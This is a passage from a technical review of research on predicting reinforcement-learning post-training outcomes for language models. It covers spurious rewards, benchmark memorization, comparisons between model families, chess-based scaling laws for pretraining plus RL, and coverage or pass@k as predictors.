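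Shao and colleagues identified writing code as one such behavior. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B included Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Its answers were correct 61 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90 percent or more. OLMo2-7B-SFT included code in 98 percent of its answers, but those were correct only 21 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for its answers without code. Most of the Llama models never wrote code.

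They then tested whether the code caused the gains. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2. Making a model use an existing behavior more often can therefore help or harm, depending on how well the model performs it. But code doesn't fully explain the gains. When the team rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained as much on MATH-500 as before, though less on harder tests.

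An irrelevant prompt can produce similar gains. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes one that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before anyone credits RL with better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Their objection also applies to fitted curves, because a badly chosen prompt lowers the starting score and makes the early part of the curve steeper.

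### Clipping, memory or a strong starting point

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so random rewards should not push the model in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, in proportion to that probability. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Clipping therefore favors what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code. When the team turned clipping off, whether a run improved or got worse was a matter of chance.

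Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs on the same model, scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, so clipping is unlikely to explain a 20-point gain.

Memorization may also explain the gains from random rewards, because Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappear on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models.

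Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell but that of the problems and answers together rose, which means the model got worse at predicting the text before the answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. By copying internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original, Yan and colleagues traced the recall of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower scores on the contaminated tests by adjusting particular neurons in those layers.

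This is strong evidence that memorization contributes to the MATH-500 gains, though memorization doesn't explain all of them. The model still improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues treat as free of leaked problems, and the same questions improved with correct, wrong and random rewards. They suggest that the model was learning to set out its answers better. They also found signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B, so a curve measured with a newer Qwen model on an old benchmark needs checking on problems that the model can't have seen.

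Chen and colleagues argue that a model's strength matters more than contamination. With random rewards and no clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, although its gradients exploded around step 150. It made a comparable gain with clipping. Early in training, QwQ-32B also improved on past AIME problems, on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no lasting progress. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be just as contaminated as the 7B model, did not make similar gains on MATH-500.

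The two successes are weaker counterexamples than they appear. QwQ is a Qwen model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning from its R1 model, and Chen and colleagues accept that ordinary Llama models get worse with random rewards. They also report contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama base and the R1 teacher. The experiment shows that a Llama-family model can gain from random rewards after suitable fine-tuning, but it can't rule out that memorization contributed.

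Chen and colleagues' theory is also incomplete, because it helps explain why strong models have smoother curves under random rewards but not why their scores go up. Suppose a model writes G answers to a problem and n of them are correct. They calculate how much of the push toward correct answers is lost on average when a coin flip sets the rewards, and get n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 3 if 12 are, so a stronger model loses less. But it is also 3 if only 4 are correct. In every case the loss equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so the average push is zero.

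### One model at different points in its pretraining

Comparisons between model families change many things at once, including architecture, vocabulary and training data. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided most of these differences by comparing two saved versions of a single model, OLMo-2 7B. One came from the end of its main pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens. The other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from the curated mixture that OLMo's developers used for the next stage. The extra tokens add only about 0.1 percent to the total, so a law based on parameter and token counts would predict nearly the same results for both versions.

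Mao and colleagues collected answers from each version, assigned coin-flip rewards, and trained both versions on exactly the same answers and rewards. They ran every combination 16 times:

| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
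| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more from either set of answers. The theory of Chen and colleagues can't explain this, because both versions saw the same number of correct answers and the same accidental rewards. Something about the model must also matter. Memorization isn't a complete explanation either, since Mao and colleagues also found gains on synthetic problems.

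The run that scored 80.0 gained 66.5 points, nearly all of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained between them. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average. A large gain from random rewards became possible after the extra pretraining, but with these answers it was still rare. This may partly explain why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit in OLMo.

A result from RL with correct rewards is stronger evidence against a simple scaling law. Two versions of OLMo with the same architecture and number of parameters both solved 3.5 percent of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same RL, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. Architecture, parameter count and starting accuracy together are therefore not enough to predict what RL will achieve.

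Mao and colleagues describe a progression in which even correct rewards do little early in pretraining. Later, correct rewards work but random ones remain weak. Once the curated stage begins, random rewards sometimes produce large gains too. If other model families follow the same progression, some of the differences between them may reflect how far along it they are.

### The same math problems for Qwen and Gemma

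With correct rewards, a change of base model can still reverse the effect of training on tests outside the trained subject. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley, reports a direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 math problems for 200 steps, then tested both on math and on 14 other tasks. Some of the scores before and after RL:

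| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| MATH-500 (math) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| CodeContests (coding) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

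In math, both models improved on three of the four tests, though Qwen gained much more. On 8 of the 14 other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse. Gemma's planning scores fell, which a formula fitted to Qwen's planning scores would not have predicted.

Part of the contrast may come from the models' earlier training rather than their families. The Qwen model was a base model, while Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions. A base model can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected form, which is probably one reason Qwen's score on CoQA, a reading test, rose from 11.8 to 53.6. On ACPBench, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions but ended up about a point apart. A few of the reversals are also tiny. On HEAD-QA, a test of healthcare knowledge, for example, Qwen gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.5.

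The losses don't always mean a model has forgotten something. On one ToolUse problem, the original Qwen model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. After RL, it made the same request, but then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the request, so the grader marked it wrong. Long reasoning may be useful in math, but this test requires the model to stop after making the request.

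Supervised fine-tuning also had inconsistent effects. Cheng and colleagues trained both models to imitate 40,000 math solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on all 14 other tasks, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. The solutions came from a model in Qwen's own family, which may have made it easier for Qwen to learn from them without losing other abilities. If so, the effect of a fine-tuning dataset depends on how well the model that generated it matches the model being trained, as well as on the number of examples and the size of the trained model.

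### Adding 5,000 coding problems

Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen on the same math problems plus 5,000 coding problems, which made up about a tenth of the new mixture. After 200 steps, the model scored 46.2 percent on the math test AIME 2024, compared with 33.1 percent without the coding problems. In the log-linear fits, a tenfold increase in compute added about 22 points on that test with the coding problems and 13 without. The effect of a mixture on the fitted coefficients varies between setups, however. When Khatri and colleagues trained on math and code together, the fitted math ceiling hardly changed.

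The change in coverage, or pass@k for a large k, was less clear. With 1,024 attempts at each of 377 CodeContests problems, the models did as follows:

| Model | Solved on an average attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 19.7% | 238 |
| After RL on math | 25.8% | 240 |
| After RL on math and code | 31.6% | 228 |

RL on math raised coverage by two problems, and RL on the mixture lowered it. A gain of two problems is no evidence of an increase, and the drop isn't conclusive either, so these results don't establish the reversal that Cheng and colleagues describe. The base model solved 22 problems that the mixed-data model never did, and the mixed-data model solved 12 that the base model never did. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time.

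Some changes on individual problems are too large to be chance. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, including at least one that sorted the list first and was fast enough. After RL on the mixture, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote exceeded the time limit. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the base model never succeeded, and the model trained on the mixture succeeded 74 times. Average accuracy can rise steadily while a model stops solving some problems it used to solve, and a scaling law for pass@1 would not predict that loss.

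The same coding problems also seemed to raise coverage on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solves. Coverage was 34 percent before RL, 51 percent after RL on math and 67 percent after RL on the mixture.

These results are consistent with RL changing how often a model uses each of its strategies. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort answers to 240 questions by method. After RL on math, the average number of methods in 16 answers to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 percent of the answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though the base model might have used it in a larger sample. In their theory, this kind of reweighting produces both gains and losses. As with Qwen's Python habit, the result depends on which strategies the model already has and whether the test rewards them.

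### Which formula won depended on the mixture

Cheng and colleagues fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear law to both Qwen runs through step 200. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the GPU-hours, and compared the results with the forecasts. The two laws were often almost indistinguishable before step 200.

After step 200, the run on math alone stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run on math and code began to level off, so the log-linear law overestimated its scores by a growing margin, and the sigmoid predicted it better on MATH-500, AIME, ACPBench and the average score. A developer who tested the formulas on only one mixture would have picked the wrong formula for the other.

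The apparent change of shape may be only a change of coefficients. Well below its ceiling, a sigmoid is close to a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so the results would look much the same if both runs followed sigmoids and the one with coding problems was nearer its ceiling. The experiment can't settle this, because the math run hadn't leveled off by step 350.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the weaker forecasts for coding and planning to noise in training, which may matter more outside math because the gains there were smaller. During the math run, the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, rose by only 5.9 points, compared with 18.8 on AIME 2024, so random fluctuations of a point or two would hide much more of the LiveCodeBench trend. The fitted sigmoid for LiveCodeBench had a ceiling of 100 percent and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, so the data barely constrained either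 value. For the mixed run, measuring compute in training steps instead of GPU-hours lowered the fitted LiveCodeBench ceiling from 48.5 to 38.0 percent.

Math was also what both runs mainly rewarded. The math run affected coding and planning only indirectly, through whatever habits carried over, which can help at one point in training and hurt at another. Average scores were easier to forecast because the fluctuations of separate tests partly cancel, but the average is a less useful target because it can follow its curve while one of its component abilities declines.

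### Whether "family" stands for something measurable

Most of these reversals involved bad rewards or tests outside the trained subject. With correct rewards and tests in that subject, nearly all the finished models improved, though by very different amounts. A conditional law can allow for those differences, and could also allow for many of the reversals if developers could predict which models would show them.

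Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that model family is a proxy for how well pretraining has prepared a model for the subject. They trained Qwen and Llama models on too few problems, with wrong labels, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on only eight math problems. Its training reward leveled off after 302 steps, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained the same way, leveled off after 55 steps with a gain of 10.8 points, having memorized the eight problems. A forecast based on training reward would have ranked Llama higher, because it reached a perfect reward much sooner.

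The families also differed in how much label error they could tolerate. Qwen models still improved on math and science when 70 percent of the labels were wrong, while Llama models did clearly worse once half were wrong. But on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen models also did worse with half of the labels wrong, so the difference can't be a fixed property of the Qwen family.

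Rewards that used no correct labels changed the shape of the performance curve. Performance collapsed in every setting when the reward was the model's own confidence. When the reward was agreement with the majority of the model's answers, only the math-specialized Qwen models improved. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as it learned to give the same answer every time.

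Rahman and colleagues then tried to make a Llama model behave more like Qwen. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of math. Next, they fine-tuned both the original and the further-pretrained version on 43,500 math problems, using either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Finally, they ran RL with eight problems, with 70 percent wrong labels, and with majority-vote rewards:

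| Preparation before RL | Eight problems | 70% wrong labels | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction tuning | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Final solutions only | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Full reasoning | modest gain | no gain | modest gain |
| More math pretraining, final solutions only | little or no gain | modest gain | little or no gain |
| More math pretraining, full reasoning | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

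Further pretraining on math mostly failed on its own. The model also needed examples of reasoning, so more math in pretraining doesn't fully explain the difference between Qwen and Llama. Rahman and colleagues changed a Llama model that gained nothing from weak supervision into one that improved in all three settings, so the original failure can't have been due to the model's architecture or size.

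The experiment is good evidence that preparation can change whether RL works, but weaker evidence that anyone can measure that preparation beforehand. Rahman and colleagues propose measuring it by faithfulness, the share of answers whose reasoning supports the conclusion, as judged by another language model. Llama's correct answers were much less faithful than Qwen's on math, but all the models scored high on science, and Llama and Qwen were about equal on graph puzzles. To separate the models in all three subjects, Rahman and colleagues had to measure how varied the faithful answers were. They didn't fit a formula for making forecasts from this measure, and they tested their intervention on only one 3-billion-parameter model in one subject.

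A usable measure would have to distinguish between models that look alike on simpler measures, such as the two versions of OLMo that both started at 3.5 percent and ended more than 46 points apart. Pretraining loss is an obvious candidate because developers already track it.

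## Experiments that follow models from pretraining through reinforcement learning

To test whether pretraining loss predicts post-training outcomes, researchers need to vary pretraining in a controlled way and then give every base model the same post-training. Few groups can afford to do this with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), uses chess instead and proposes a single formula for both stages.

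### Chess in place of language

The models read games as text. Four tokens describe each move (the piece, its starting square, its destination and a flag for special cases such as check), and the vocabulary has only 81 tokens. Shen and colleagues assembled 54 billion tokens of games people played on the website Lichess in 2022. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token. Loss on held-out games followed the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with a floor of about 0.41.

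SFT then taught the models to reason before moving. The reasoning consists of possible continuations of the game rather than words. A pretrained 200-million-parameter model proposed the continuations, and a chess engine picked the best one as the answer to imitate. In RL, the models attempted puzzles with one correct solution each, and a model earned a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

The team pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, but used only four sizes for RL (20, 50, 200 and 680 million). They took several versions of each size with different amounts of pretraining, 36 in all. Each version went through the same SFT and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL.

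### The joint law

Their formula is

R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) · (log C − log C_ref)

R is pass@1 on 554 puzzles of intermediate difficulty after C operations of RL, and the logarithms are base ten. L_pt is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The team set C_ref, a fixed amount of RL compute, at 10^20 operations. The second term is zero when C equals C_ref, so f is the score at that amount of compute. The function g is the slope, the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Each base model therefore follows a log-linear law in which the score at C_ref depends on its pretraining loss and the slope depends on its size and its pretraining tokens.

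The fitted height is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85L)

With these constants, lowering the loss from 0.55 to 0.50 raises the predicted score from 14 to 24 percent. The loss can't fall below its floor, so f can't rise above about 68 percent.

The slope, meaning the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, is a linear function of log T and log N, where T is pretraining tokens and N is parameters. Tokens affect the slope more than model size does. When the team refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, ten times the pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, while ten times the parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Tan and colleagues made the slope depend on model size alone and did not include pretraining tokens.

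Models with lower loss almost always scored higher after RL. The rank correlation between loss and score rose in magnitude from 0.93 to 0.99 as the team moved the reference point from 10^16 to 10^20 operations. The correlation between the slope and log T was 0.84. Because the models came in four sizes, the correlation between loss and score is a real test of the link between pretraining and outcome, and its value of 0.99 suggests that size matters little beyond its effect on loss.

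The 0.99 figure depends partly on extrapolation. By the team's method of counting compute, a 20-million-parameter model uses less than 10^19 operations in 5,000 steps, even if every answer reaches the length limit. Its score at the reference point therefore comes from extending a straight line to at least ten times the compute it used. That score depends on both the height and the slope of the line, which improve with pretraining, so extrapolation may strengthen the correlation. But it doesn't create the correlation, since at 10^18 operations, much closer to what the small models used, the fit to loss still accounted for 97 percent of the variation in scores. Right after SFT, before any RL, it accounted for only 70 percent.

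### How well it forecasts

Shen and colleagues tested the law by holding out runs, refitting it on the rest and predicting the missing scores. In the table, the typical error is the root mean square error in percentage points:

| Held out | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One run, with its pretraining loss measured | 1.0 |
| One run, with its pretraining loss predicted from N and T | 1.9 |
| All 20-million-parameter runs | 1.3 |
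| All 50-million-parameter runs | 1.6 |
| All 200-million-parameter runs | 1.7 |
| All 680-million-parameter runs | 4.8 |

Only the last row is a forecast for a model larger than any in the fit. That model is 3.4 times the size of the largest one fitted, a somewhat longer extrapolation than in the cross-size forecasts for language models, and the error is nearly three times that of the other sizes. The team expects an error of at least 4.8 points for any model larger than 680 million parameters. Four extra runs at 32 and 410 million parameters, both within the fitted range, gave an error of 2.3 points.

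The law predicts a run's overall level better than how it changes during training. When the pretraining loss was itself predicted from N and T, the median forecast fit its run worse than a flat line at the run's own average would have. The team points out that some runs hardly rose, so an error of two points can exceed the entire rise. A setup mistake may also have affected the comparison between model sizes. A setting that helps models handle longer inputs never took effect during SFT, and correcting it helped the smaller models most.

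### How much compute to give RL

A developer with a fixed compute budget can pretrain longer and start RL from a better model, or stop earlier and leave more compute for RL. Shen and colleagues combined the joint law with their pretraining formula to find the split with the highest predicted score at each budget. The predicted best share for RL rose from about 20 percent, where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice, to about 28 percent, where the 680-million-parameter model was. In actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total budget grew.

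At small compute budgets, the best split puts nearly all the compute into pretraining, because RL achieves little when it starts from a weak model. At larger budgets, further pretraining lowers the loss more and more slowly, and additional compute is better used for RL. A fairly wide range of splits gives almost the same predicted score, so the exact percentages matter less than the trend. The team doesn't offer the percentages as guidance for language models, which have a far larger vocabulary and give answers that are harder to check.

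### Where the chess law stops working

The relationship between tokens and slope does not hold on easy puzzles. The 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon solve most of them, and a model with little left to gain has a shallow slope however well it was pretrained. Someone who fitted the law to these puzzles could conclude that more pretraining makes RL less effective. The team left out the hardest puzzles because these models rarely solve any of them. The law therefore applies to problems within a range of difficulty, and that range moves as models improve.

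RL also improved pass@16 much less than pass@1. The smallest model's pass@16 rose sharply at first, but for the larger models it stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and further pretraining often raised it more than the same compute spent on RL. The probabilities of individual moves may explain why. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely.

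To test whether the pattern holds for language, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 200 billion tokens, 70 percent of them from a math corpus. They saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each with the same SFT on about 860,000 math solutions, then the same RL on about 25,000 problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with log T.

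But all 14 versions come from one run of one model. Within a run, loss falls as tokens and compute rise, so loss, tokens and compute would all predict the outcome about equally well. Only the chess experiments, which used four model sizes, can show that loss is the better predictor, but every chess model was trained on the same collection of games.

### Changing what the pretraining data contains

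The joint law has a term for the number of pretraining tokens but none for what they contain. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) changed the contents, pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them math. They then ran RL, without SFT, on versions saved during pretraining. RL worked surprisingly early. On the version saved after 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from about 2 to 18 percent.

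On the harder MATH test, RL without SFT lagged behind the usual sequence of SFT and then RL. The team first tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, pretrained on the same text. It scored higher than the small model both before and after RL, but it didn't gain more from RL. They also tried mixing another 10 billion tokens, mostly math and reasoning, into the small model's pretraining, which led to much larger gains from RL. The extra tokens added only about a fifth to the small model's original pretraining compute, while the larger model took about four times that original amount.

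The extra text also made the dataset larger, but the added size probably had little effect. Based on the slopes from the chess experiments, 20 percent more tokens would add little more than a tenth of a point per tenfold increase in RL compute. More than a billion of the added tokens were solutions to problems in the style of the MATH test, so this was a strong and favorable intervention. The result is good evidence that parameter and token counts can't determine how much RL will help. It's weaker evidence against pretraining loss as a predictor, because Bansal and colleagues didn't compare models with equal loss, and the added math presumably lowered the loss on math text.

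Base models with a higher pass@k generally also had a higher pass@k after RL, and on MATH this held across all three pretraining setups. The team gives no formula or correlation for the relationship, and measured both pass@k values on the same test problems.

Even a perfect measurement of the base model would not explain every outcome. For versions with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RL sometimes worked with one random seed and failed with another, and the main results show the favorable seeds. Two runs from the same base model had nearly identical training rewards, yet one improved greatly on GSM8K and the other hardly at all. This dependence on the seed disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

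These experiments may also explain the flat pass@16 in chess. Bansal and colleagues found that RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, while RL directly on the base model raised both. The chess models always went through SFT before RL, so a law relating pretraining to pass@k might look different without SFT.

Among models of the same size, lower pretraining loss can even predict worse performance after fine-tuning. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by training it on a further 100 billion tokens with different objectives, data mixtures and filters. They fine-tuned every variant on question answering and commonsense reasoning, then compared all 1,225 pairs. The variant with the lower perplexity did better after SFT in only 33 to 38 percent of pairs,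 depending on the task, which is worse than the 50 percent expected by chance.

The objectives probably account for much of this. Some variants learned to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token, which makes them worse at next-token prediction but not necessarily worse after SFT. Perplexity on filling gaps picked the better variant in 61 to 70 percent of pairs. The best single predictor, right in 70 to 77 percent of pairs, was the base model's score on questions with retrieved documents, with five worked examples in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues didn't run RL, and their figures combine variants that differ in objective with variants that differ in data, so they don't show how well loss predicts outcomes when only the data varies. But they show that a relationship across scales may not help developers choose between models of the same size, as they often must.

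### Measuring again after SFT

Before RL starts, developers can also measure the SFT model's accuracy, and teams often pick the model that scores highest. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) used more than a million GPU-hours of math training to test whether this works. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy after SFT accounted for only 43 percent of the variation in accuracy after RL.

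Repeating the SFT data can make a model's score before RL misleading. Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, kept improving during SFT through four passes over the same examples, but its score after RL stopped rising after two. Choosing short solutions for SFT can also make the score misleading. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its accuracy rises faster than with randomly chosen examples, but after RL it scores well below a model trained on the random examples.

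Kang and colleagues tried two other predictors. One is the loss on SFT examples held out from training, which climbs when a model has repeated its data too often. O'Neill and colleagues had seen the same climb while scores on the trained task held steady or improved, which made the loss look like the less reliable guide. For forecasting RL it was the better one. The other predictor is pass@64. The table gives R² for each predictor, using a line that the team fitted to half of the SFT models and tested on the other half:

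| Model | What varied in SFT | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | number of examples and passes | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | number of examples and passes | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | which examples | 0.58 | not comparable | 0.92 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | which examples | 0.73 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Predicting the actual score after RL still requires RL runs on some of the SFT models to fit the line, but ranking the models doesn't require any. Ranking them by pass@64 gave rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with the results after RL, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for ranking by accuracy. The drawback is the amount of sampling, since the team generated 256 answers to every problem.

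The last two rows omit held-out loss because each SFT dataset had its own held-out examples, so differences in loss partly reflect how predictable the text is rather than how good the model is. Pretraining loss has the same weakness when models are pretrained on different corpora.

Kang and colleagues left a third model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, out of the statistics because there was almost no variation in its final scores to predict. SFT raised its accuracy substantially, but its score after RL was about the same whatever the number of SFT examples, and repeating the examples lowered that score.

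### The coverage principle

The way RL learns suggests why pass@k is informative. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, a group of eight answers has a 57 percent chance of containing a correct one. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is below 1 percent, and a group with no correct answers gives the model nothing to learn from. How much RL can improve the model therefore depends on how many problems the model can solve within the available samples, and average accuracy may not show that number.

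Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, made this idea precise. They define

Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N]

Here π is the distribution of answers in the pretraining data, π̂ is the model's distribution, and the probability is over prompts x and answers y from the data. Lower values are better, despite the quantity's name, because it is the share of the data's answers that are at least N times rarer under the model than in the data. The definition also works with an ideal solver's answers in place of the data's. Chen and colleagues prove that, in that case, a model that samples about N answers and keeps the best one falls short of the ideal solver's success rate by roughly Cov_N.

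The loss contains less information. For a fixed dataset, it equals a floor plus a KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the same ratio. If a model gives every answer in the data about 2.7 times too little probability, that average is 1. It is also 1 for a second model that gives nine-tenths of the answers exactly the right probability and the remaining tenth about 22,000 times too little, so the two models have the same loss. A hundred attempts per problem would make up for the first model's deficit but would almost never produce the answers that the second model makes too rare, and RL can't reward answers that never appear.

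Chen and colleagues observed something similar in small models trained on a graph-reasoning task. The KL divergence fell throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N about as well as KL divergence did for small N, and better for large N.

This leaves the question of why pretraining, which minimizes loss, should produce good coverage at all. A simple inequality connects them:

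Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

The inequality is nearly useless for long answers, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over a thousand tokens. With N = 1,000, the inequality then gives an upper bound of 1.7 on Cov_N, which is a probability and so can't exceed 1 anyway.

Their main theorem gives a limit that doesn't grow with length in this way. The proof considers the model that best fits the training data. Each training answer that a model makes N times too rare lowers its log-likelihood by at least log N, so a model with many such answers would fit worse than the true distribution and couldn't be the best fit. Rare answers that never appear in training hurt coverage much less than they hurt loss. If an answer has a probability of 1 percent, a training set of 50 examples has a 61 percent chance of not containing it. The best fit then gives the answer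 zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite but leaves only 1 percent of cases uncovered.

The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data exactly, and the link to the task assumes that the data contains good answers to it. More importantly, the proof is about sampling many answers and keeping the best, not about RL. Chen and colleagues describe the connection to RL as less well understood, so coverage plausibly explains the pass@k results but is not yet a theory of them. Coverage also usually can't be computed, because that requires the true probabilities of the data, so pass@k is used as a practical substitute.

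Small experiments with RL give similar results. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, used artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models could perform every skill reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and RL failed to improve them. RL started working after a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions. Qu also warns that pass@k at large k overstates ability when answers are easy to guess, and recommends checking the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers.

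### When the corpus changes

Coverage may explain why loss predicts results after RL well in chess and less well elsewhere. When models share a corpus and an SFT recipe, as in chess, they have the same minimum loss and the same good answers to learn, so a lower loss usually means better coverage of the task. When their corpora differ, two models can reach the same loss because one predicts web text better and the other predicts math better. The second is likely to cover more correct answers to math problems.

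That is still more an argument than a measurement, because none of these teams gave the same RL to base models trained on different corpora but matched in loss on the same text. The nearest comparison is the pair of OLMo versions that Mao and colleagues trained with correct rewards, but those two started with equal accuracy, not necessarily equal loss. The chess setup would suit this experiment because the team can filter games by player strength. It could then compare models trained on weak players' games with models trained on strong players' games, at equal loss on the same held-out games.

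### When the model family changes

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison across families in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*. They tested 16 base models from six families, including Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, with 4 billion to about a trillion parameters. A base model often can't follow a request well enough for its answer to be graded, so they had each model choose between two existing answers instead of measuring loss or pass@k. One answer met every item on a checklist, and the other was about as long but broke several. The requests covered medicine, law and finance, complicated instructions and creative writing.

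The share of correct choices correlated above 0.9 with the scores of the finished, instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with results on the medical benchmark. The developers post-trained their models with different recipes, so the result doesn't depend on one recipe. But developers with strong base models may also be good at post-training, which could explain part of the correlation. The models also span a 250-fold range of sizes, so a high correlation doesn't show that the measure can distinguish models of similar size.

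It may also partly measure whether some base models can handle the format at all, since the test items average more than 11,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B was right in only 41 percent of cases on average, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

In a more controlled test, Li and colleagues gave three of the base models the same RL on medical questions for 200 steps. The models finished in the predicted order, with Qwen2.5-14B first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last. A prediction from size alone would have ranked Qwen2.5-7B above Qwen3-4B. But a random ranking of three models would be correct one time in six, and all three are Qwen models. Kang and colleagues covered Llama and Mistral but fitted a separate line for each family, so a developer who switches families would have to run RL on several models from the new family before trusting a forecast of their scores.

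## What a good fit can and cannot show

Many formulas in post-training research fit their data with an R² above 0.95. But two curves can be nearly identical over the measured range and far apart beyond it, so a good fit is only part of the evidence for a scaling law.

### One set of points, several ceilings

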